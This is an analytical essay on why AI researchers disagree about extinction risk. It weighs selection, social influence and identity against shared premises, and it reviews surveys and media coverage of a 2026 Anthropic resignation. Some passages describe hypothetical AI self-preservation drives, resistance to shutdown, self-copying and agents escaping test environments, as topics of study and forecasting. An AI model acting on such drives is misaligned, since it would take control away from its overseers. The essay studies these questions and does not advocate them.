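Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 3%. The average is 5.7%. Now suppose that 20% of the more worried group and 1% of the rest go into AI safety. The field gains 20 people at 30% and 9 people at 3%, so its average is about 22%. The average among those who stay behind falls only slightly, to 5.2%. A survey would find that the safety researchers' average estimate was about four times that of their former colleagues, even though nobody had changed their mind.

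The 22% in this example comes entirely from who chose to join, so it isn't evidence that the danger is greater than 5.7%. It isn't evidence of a smaller danger either, because the worried 100 may have been right from the start.

If selection explains the gap, people who enter AI safety should already be worried about AI, and they should tend to be pessimistic in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds signs of this general pessimism in the tournament's results and calls it "correlated pessimism". Participants who worried most about AI also tended to worry more about a catastrophe largely unrelated to AI. The paper suggests that unusually pessimistic people choose to study catastrophes and become experts in them. They then seldom see their forecasts proved wrong, whereas a superforecaster who is too optimistic loses points when forecasts fail.

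The same pattern would appear if some people give higher probabilities than others for any unlikely event. So far, the superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than the experts have.

Selection can also lower a group's estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, mention career choice as one reason AI researchers' estimates might be too low. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to build it. Superforecasters qualify by doing well on short-range questions, where the right answer is often that little will change. This may favour people who also expect little change over a century.

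### Social influence

A student like the one in Ahmed and colleagues' study, who gets friends, reading and a job from the AI safety community, may come to share its estimates of extinction risk. If this explains the gap between groups, people's estimates should rise after they join the field and gradually fall back if they leave.

Suppose nine researchers would each put the risk of extinction at 5% on their own, while a respected tenth puts it at 30%. If each of the nine moves halfway towards the tenth, their estimates rise to 17.5%. A survey would then show ten worried experts, although only one of them reached that view independently. The nine may be sensible to adjust, because the tenth may have studied the matter for longer. But anyone who counts the ten answers as independent evidence would be mistaken.

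Researchers can also lower one another's estimates. If one researcher in a group of ten gives 0.1%, the other nine drop to about 2.5%. Superforecasters often talk to one another, and so do engineers in departments where worrying about extinction would seem eccentric.

Funding can also spread a view. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy came to treat AI safety as a priority. Its staff talked informally with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, concluded that no academic field was the obvious place to find experts on the subject. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Nick Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

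It was reasonable for foundations to consult people who were worried about extinction risk, because few others had studied the question. But when a foundation then funds research on those worries, it enlarges the group whose opinions appear in later surveys. This could happen even if nobody adjusted their opinions to please a funder.

### Identity

Dan Kahan, who teaches law and psychology at Yale, has studied why Americans disagree so sharply about climate change. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but that person can lose the trust of friends who think otherwise. So people tend, mostly without noticing, to believe evidence that supports their group's position and to find fault with evidence against it. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. If he is right, people who reason well should disagree more, because they are better at defending what their side believes.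 In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, he and his colleagues found that cultural groups disagreed most about climate change among people who scored highest on scientific knowledge and numeracy.

Social and professional incentives could also influence a person's p(doom). One programmer's estimate will not affect whether humanity survives, but saying 50% rather than 5% may well affect what the programmer's friends think. A safety researcher whose estimate fell to 0.1% would have one less reason to do the job, and a well-known accelerationist whose estimate rose to 20% might lose followers.

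The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had proposed a related idea in *Risk and Culture* (1982). According to their cultural theory of risk, people pay most attention to the dangers that support their preferred way of organising society. Egalitarians stress dangers they can blame on big business, such as pollution. Individualists play down those dangers, because taking them seriously would mean restricting markets. Hierarchists trust established authorities and worry more about disorder.

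Accelerationists fit the individualist type well, but the theory does worse with the other camps. It implies that egalitarians should be the most willing to believe that a few large companies are about to kill everyone, yet AI ethics researchers, whose values are mostly egalitarian, are among the most dismissive of that idea. AI safety researchers tend to like technology, yet some of them want a worldwide ban on the most powerful AI. A defender of the theory could reply that extinction doesn't fit egalitarians' concern with inequality because it threatens rich and poor alike. But if the theory can explain either response from egalitarians, it doesn't predict much about who will believe in the risk.

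Another argument against the word "doomer" is that it turns an opinion into an identity and divides people into doomers and non-doomers. Someone who says "given the evidence I have seen, I think catastrophe is likely" can change their mind when the evidence changes, but this is harder once the opinion is part of who they are. The investor Paul Graham argued in 2009 that people can't have a fruitful argument about something that is part of their identity, and advised them to let as few things into it as possible. A phrase like "people who put the chance above 80%" is clumsier, but it describes an estimate that people can more easily revise.

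The label "AI doomer" can't have created the gap between the groups' estimates. The tournament ended in October 2022, several months before the term began to appear in headlines, and its participants already disagreed widely. At most, the label makes it harder for people to narrow their disagreement.

### Shared premises

Two people may disagree on many questions about AI because they disagree on whether AI systems will always be tools or will have goals of their own. If the systems will always be tools, people can switch them off when they misbehave, research on controlling them is not urgent, and more capable ones are mostly good news. Each of these conclusions is in doubt if the systems will have their own goals. People who share a premise can therefore agree on many questions even if they have never met.

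As in Carlsmith's table, modest differences at each step multiply into much larger ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong. Someone who gives each about a two-thirds chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 20%. Someone who gives each a little under one in five arrives at 0.12%. The totals differ by a factor of almost 170, though the estimates at each step differ by a factor of only 3.6. A gap at every step can easily arise if one judgement about AI shifts all four estimates in the same direction.

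If shared premises explain why risk estimates differ between groups, certain beliefs about AI should tend to occur together, and anyone who changes their mind about the central premise should also change their mind about the others.

### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found bundles of roughly this kind. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

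Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. Those who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which is part of the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective. For six of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed, followed by the average rating in each occupation.

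| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
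| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The beliefs in each bundle are less closely related than its name implies. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the survey, 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is real and still think people exaggerate it.

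The averages also suggest that the occupations may be divided more by their views on control than by their views on AIs' goals. Safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than academics to expect self-preservation drives, and the two groups differed by about half a point on whether AIs will be tools. They differed by more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn an AI off. These averages are rough because there were at most ten or so safety researchers.

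### Whether familiarity causes concern

Field also asked people how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give a capable planner reasons to preserve itself and gain power. In the survey's table, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The abstract mistakenly gives this figure as 21%, which is the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

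People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that opinion, although Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong in the paper's conclusion. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

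Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may have come first. Something else may also have caused both. For example, someone who joins a safety fellowship learns the vocabulary of AI safety and spends months among worried people. If the safety researchers rated their knowledge of the term two points higher than everyone else on Field's five-point scale, that small group alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

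Familiarity with the terms also reflects contact with one community as much as knowledge of the risk. Another term on the list was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Someone could understand the danger well without having heard that phrase. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them hardly knew the standard name for the idea.

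Field also ran a small randomised experiment, which can separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose warning was mainly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, the control, was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. When respondents rated the nine statements again, their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Which text they had read made little difference.

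Field takes this as evidence that the two perspectives are robust and resist argument. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, and a passage that short seldom changes people's minds about a subject they work on.

A longer event seems to have moved people who were new to the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares had 89 people estimate the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The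 average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

The study had no control group, one of its two investigators was the speaker, and people who have just heard a warning may feel they ought to report more worry. Still, the results are some evidence that hearing the argument can increase concern, at least briefly.

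Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were not noticeably more worried than people who knew less. Self-selection may explain why this differs from Field's correlation. Everyone there had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who knew little about AI risk and weren't worried probably stayed at home. After the talk, the people who had known the least beforehand tended to give the highest estimates. People may become more worried when they first hear the argument and less worried once they have heard the replies, but two experts are far too few to establish that.

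### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who objected to using extinction probabilities in policy, hold a view similar to Field's tool perspective but more developed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects, but slowly, because people must first build products, learn to use them, and change organisations and laws.

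Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated their case in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many opportunities to intervene. They think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Unlike Field's tool perspective, Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't rely mainly on AI lacking goals. They want many of the limits on an AI system's power to be outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. People with the tool perspective also tended to want AGI sooner, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in making society resilient to whatever AI does.

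Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, describe their position as a worldview, in which assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence and predictions reinforce one another in a "tight bundle". The opposing worldview, that superintelligence is coming soon, is just as coherent to the people who hold it. This makes discussion between the two sides difficult. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, treats AI's ability to improve itself as a central question and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it. They replied that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. They also warn that combining parts of both worldviews may lead to contradictions.

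But Narayanan and Kapoor say in the same guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set without the other. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that many readers have done so. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from releasing some products. These views are consistent, because criminals can misuse AI before employers have reorganised work around it.

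*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the popularity of the essay it answers mainly to people wanting that essay to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish. This explanation may well be right about some readers, but it is no better as evidence about AI than the claim that extinction warnings come from a longing for the apocalypse.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics were unconcerned mainly because they didn't know the arguments. If so, those who studied the arguments thoroughly should have become more worried. The institute used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them, and published its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024.

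The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the concerned group. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups does not measure how much experts in general disagree.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work.

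| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the sceptics' arguments may not have caused the drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

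Each group understood the other's arguments well enough to summarise them, and both expected powerful AI to arrive. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A difference of less than fourfold on each of four such questions would be enough to reduce an estimate of 20% to 0.12%.

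The institute thinks these disagreements reflect more general ones. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the example of humans, whose arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

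The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. To show how informative a good crux was, the institute describes a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, as they must if the person is consistent.

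One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. That seems a small effect for one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks. If a single question could settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably have disagreed less to begin with. Much of what they disagree about would also happen long after 2030.

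Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Social influence could explain this, but so could the reasonable assumption that trusted colleagues would change their minds only if they had learnt something important. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely, but it couldn't tell which was correct.

Identity-protective cognition could explain why the groups' estimates moved so little, but several details don't fit it well. Some sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance. The two groups also gave fairly similar forecasts for the next thousand years. People who were mainly protecting their group identity would have had little reason to concede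 these points.

### What the two sides argue about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reaches a similar view of the dispute with a different method. The study used language models to identify the conclusions about AI that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, along with the stated and unstated premises behind them. Human reviewers checked a sample. On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then looked for the premises behind each contradiction.

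About 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, such as whether a network of well-behaved AIs could stop a bad one. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and only 11% about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

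Koçak and colleagues summarise the argument over extinction as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures nobody can fully foresee. This is close to Field's distinction between tools and agents, which is some evidence that the distinction is real. However, guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and a host's questions influence which reasons they give.

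Koçak and colleagues also argue that theories based on worldviews and moral values would not have predicted so much disagreement about causes and forecasts. This is unfair to Kahan's theory, because his main finding about climate change was that people with different values disagree about facts, such as whether human activity is warming the planet. Someone protecting an identity would rarely say so, and would instead find reasons to doubt the other side's causal claims. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the reasons people give, which may not be what led to their opinions. Their results therefore can't show what caused the disagreement, although they do show what it is about.

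### How to tell the explanations apart

Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't fully explain the difference, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew them well and still put the risk at 0.12%. Selection almost certainly contributes, since how worried people are presumably affects whether they choose to work on AI risk. None of these studies measures how much it contributes.

A survey taken at one time can't distinguish selection from social influence. If safety researchers average 22%, they may have held that estimate when they entered the field, or they may have entered at 5.7% and become more worried afterwards. To find out, someone would have to ask a large group of doctoral students for their estimates before they choose a speciality and again a few years later. Even if estimates rose among those who went into safety, they might have learnt something or simply conformed.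 A comparison group that studied the same material without joining the community would help separate these explanations.

The adversarial collaboration offers a way to test whether shared premises or identity better explains each group's estimates. In 2023, its participants recorded how much each possible answer to their crux questions would change their estimates. Most of those questions will have answers by 2030. If the participants then revise their estimates by about as much as they predicted, their premises were probably the main reason for their estimates. If they find new reasons to keep their estimates, identity becomes a more likely explanation.

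## How news media and online discussion describe people who warn of extinction

Most people hear about extinction risk from headlines, television interviews and social media rather than from Carlsmith's report or superforecasters. This coverage usually describes the person giving the warning as well as the warning itself. The choice of what to stress, called a frame, suggests what the problem is and who is to blame. For example, when a researcher leaves an AI company because they think AI is dangerous, a journalist can stress the researcher's courage, the company's motives or the reasons for thinking AI is dangerous.

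### Studies of AI news and tweets

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for recurring frames in what people write and say about AI. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million posts made by verified Twitter accounts up to 20 April 2023. They also did 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

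Their software represented each word as a point in a many-dimensional space, placing words close together if people use them in similar contexts. It then searched that space for recurring themes, and the researchers named each theme after looking at the words nearest to it. They used only the newspaper text within two sentences of a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", which came to 84 of the 789 words in the average article.

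The published selection contains nearly 70 themes, and the researchers gave two of them names that refer to existential risk. Others include cancer, self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners. Because this is only a selection, it doesn't show what percentage of coverage was about extinction, but it does suggest that extinction was one of many subjects.

The words nearest to the Twitter theme "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Twitter users evidently wrote about utopia and destruction in similar contexts. That fits Gebru and Torres's view that hope for AGI and fear of it come from the same source, although people mocking both would use the same words. The words nearest to the newspaper theme "X-risk Campaigns" included "doomsday" but also "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", so an article about banning armed robots could count towards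 this theme even if it never mentioned extinction.

Anthis and colleagues also describe earlier studies. Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits such as better health care. Gilardi and colleagues measured how much AI news there was and how positive it was, and sorted it into four narratives, which stress existential risk, support effective accelerationism, focus on the harm AI does to society now, or give a balanced view of the risks. These categories describe what a story implies about AI, not how it treats the people in it, so a respectful profile of Geoffrey Hinton and a mocking one could both belong to the existential-risk narrative.

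There is little evidence on how common extinction stories are relative to other AI news. The tweets in *Method, Mind, and Morality* end nearly six weeks before the one-sentence statement of May 2023 made extinction mainstream news, and the newspaper articles end more than two years before Coxon resigned. Any percentage would also depend on what the researchers counted. If a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a week, and five are about extinction while another 15 quote a warning in passing, the share could be 5% or 20%.

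In the interviews, people who worked in AI generally agreed that it was already having large effects on society, but they consistently treated making hard trade-offs as somebody else's responsibility. The interviewees came from LinkedIn events and were not a representative sample. Still, AI companies often say something similar about extinction risk when they say they can't slow down because of their competitors.

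### Prophets, insiders and salesmen

Five portrayals of people who warn of extinction recur in the coverage, and one is the prophet. On 12 September 2026, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) called Coxon "the newest prophet of the AI apocalypse", as AP had likened Hinton to a prophet the year before. A prophet claims knowledge that other people can't check, so calling someone a prophet encourages readers to decide whether they trust the person. The label fits Coxon poorly because much of what he wrote was about his colleagues' beliefs, which they could confirm or deny.

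Another portrayal is the insider with a conscience. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) calls Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline and stresses that he gave up his equity by leaving. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, grouped him with other researchers who had left AI companies over safety. Readers of such accounts will mostly judge his character. Someone who gives up money for a belief probably holds it sincerely, but can still be wrong. "Whistleblower" is also a little misleading, since it usually means someone who reveals wrongdoing. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what it would do under pressure in future.

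Some critics portray people who warn of extinction as salesmen and their warnings as advertising. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, published on 15 September, Hamiel (2026) repeated the phrase "human extinction humble brag", which he had used in 2024 about Sam Altman and others. This portrayal leads readers to judge the speaker's motive. It fits company executives much better than it fits someone who has just resigned.

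Some critics describe people who warn of extinction as fantasists who mistake science fiction for prediction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, complained on 10 September of a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Hamiel argued that people who have seen many films about murderous robots come to think the scenario likely. Calling the warning a fantasy at least addresses the claim itself, but it gives no reason to reject it. Hamiel's explanation could be accused of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin.

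One stereotype portrays people who warn of extinction as cult members who believe what their group believes. Dated examples that use the word "cult" are harder to find than the stereotype would suggest, but some writers come close. Watkins called Yudkowsky a "guru" in a 2025 headline, and Hamiel wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory" and that people who spread such warnings often live in bubbles. This portrayal directs attention to the group and away from the individual and the argument. It is a cruder version of the explanation that estimates differ because of social influence, without any attempt to measure that influence.

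"Doomer" can go with any of these portrayals, and it sometimes appears in the headlines of articles that take the argument seriously. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 8 October 2026) introduced an interview about what recent incidents with rogue AI agents did and did not show. Someone who read only the headline would see an unflattering label and a claim that the people it describes are wrong, but none of the evidence. Coxon himself told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" and pointed out that industry leaders had said publicly that they thought extinction was possible.

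### What Coxon wrote and how his colleagues replied

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

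Six more posts followed. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but felt they must get there first because nobody else would be as responsible. Calcalistech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his fear that the industry was entering an "endgame" it did not understand well enough to control. He suggested that preventing a race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making AI models more capable.

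Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

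Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said senior employees were more worried than junior ones and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

These replies confirm one of Coxon's claims, that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. They are much weaker evidence that it could. Three employees can report what they and their colleagues think, but they may all be wrong in the same way, particularly if they influenced one another.

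Stanciuc describes Hubinger as the person responsible for the work he was reporting on. That is a good reason to believe Hubinger when he says Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to accept his 10% figure, which also depends on how quickly AI improves, what other companies do and how governments respond. Hubinger presented the number as his own opinion.

His estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. "Within the next decade" runs to 2036, whereas "by the end of the decade" means about 2030. Readers who saw the two together could easily think Hubinger's estimate applied to Coxon's date.

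### Why this resignation attracted so much attention

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, states that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably too high, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times.

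paddo thinks that the replies explain the difference. Earlier resignations mostly met with silence from the companies, while this time people who still worked there agreed in public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, others did not, gives the replies some credit but also points to timing. Opposition to data centres had grown sharply since the spring, so a large audience already distrusted the industry.

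Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally well, so the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. It may not even show agreement, since people also share posts to ridicule them.

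All three explanations could be correct, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. Coxon told ABC that he had not hoped for a big response and took the one he got as a sign that the moment was "ripe".

### Amodei's response

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for AI companies to develop the technology more slowly. paddo reports that Amodei told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

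paddo was not impressed, arguing that Amodei had accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite treatment. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to private companies making such decisions, and Amodei's essay had Anthropic choosing its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

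Those differences are real, but "the opposite" is too strong. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reports that on the day of the CNN interview, Coxon called Amodei's essay "great" and a substantial step towards the kind of slowdown he had in mind, speaking on ABC's *This Week*. He seems to have treated the ban as one possible measure. An interview can't show whether Amodei's agreement means much, because that depends on what Anthropic does when slowing down would cost it money.

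### Television, magazines and the drift towards a deadline

ABC News introduced Coxon as "a former safety researcher", but he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. The mistake will lead viewers to assume that his job was to assess the danger. Someone who trains models knows a good deal about how fast they are improving, but has no special knowledge of whether they could kill everyone.

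Other coverage mostly focused on what should happen next. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, a *TIME* article of 15 September, described an industry struggling to turn its alarm into action. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported in *Scientific American* that security experts thought the incidents on record warranted tighter oversight, not panic. That response is useful to people on either side, because a company that can't keep an AI agent inside a test environment needs better security whether or not extinction is likely. A reporter at *Fortune* (2026) complained wearily that "another doomsday AI post" had left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

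People who repeated Coxon's warning tended to drop its qualifications. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that repeating this as a date turns a possibility into a prediction. He argues that forecasting dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 is already a strong claim, and that forecasting extinction by then also assumes that someone will deploy the systems, that safeguards will fail and that the systems will eliminate humanity.

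The media were only partly responsible for the drift. Hamiel reports that Coxon also spoke of a strong chance that everyone will die in the immediate future, a much stronger claim than "could". Coxon's first posts attributed the belief to AI developers in general. Interviewers naturally want to know what their guest believes, and the answer becomes the headline.

### Marcus's rebuttal

In one of his television interviews, Coxon told Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that readers need not worry about that scenario. He said that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks, and that attention to extinction had made matters worse.

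Marcus rejected the prediction but did not dismiss Coxon. He liked the posts because they showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, which Coxon was in a position to know after about three years at the two companies. Other statements were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and Marcus complained that the media rarely make this distinction. The distinction is sensible and applies equally to critics. Marcus's own confidence about 2030 is also a forecast, though a fairly safe one, since even someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate would expect humanity to survive until then.

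Benthall (2026) took the title of his post, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, from a phrase by Marks and asked what the phrase meant. He used a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the chance of high water, the exposure is the houses in its path, and the vulnerability is how badly water damages them. For extinction, the exposure is every human life, but Benthall found the hazard unclear because "AI" can refer to almost anything.

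His question is a fair response to a short series of social media posts, but less fair to the wider literature, since Carlsmith defined the systems he was worried about and listed six conditions for a catastrophe. Hamiel's advice to always ask how AI would kill everyone is good, but his claim that "doomers" never have any specifics is false. He makes a better point about definitions when he notes that disempowerment is quite different from death. He says his own p(doom) is above zero if it includes disempowerment.

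### The attacks on Coxon, and how long he worked at Anthropic

Some of Coxon's critics said very little about AI. Marcus, who disagreed with him about extinction, wrote that people "apparently on the right" were trying to assassinate Coxon's character. They circulated false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, described him as an entry-level employee, and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thought "entry-level" was absurd for someone who had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

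Accounts of his time at Anthropic conflict. Critics said he was there for six weeks. paddo says four months but also cites a report that he joined in July 2026, which would make it less than three months by 8 September. The headline of the Associated Press story in Fortune refers to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although the article correctly says that he spent those years at both companies.

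Axios, the best source, interviewed Coxon the day after he resigned. He said he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their equity vested. The four-month figure is his own, but it is unflattering and consistent with his statement that he left two months before vesting. His first post said he had spent "the last three years" doing research at both companies. That total was accurate but easy to misread as three years at each or a long career at Anthropic.

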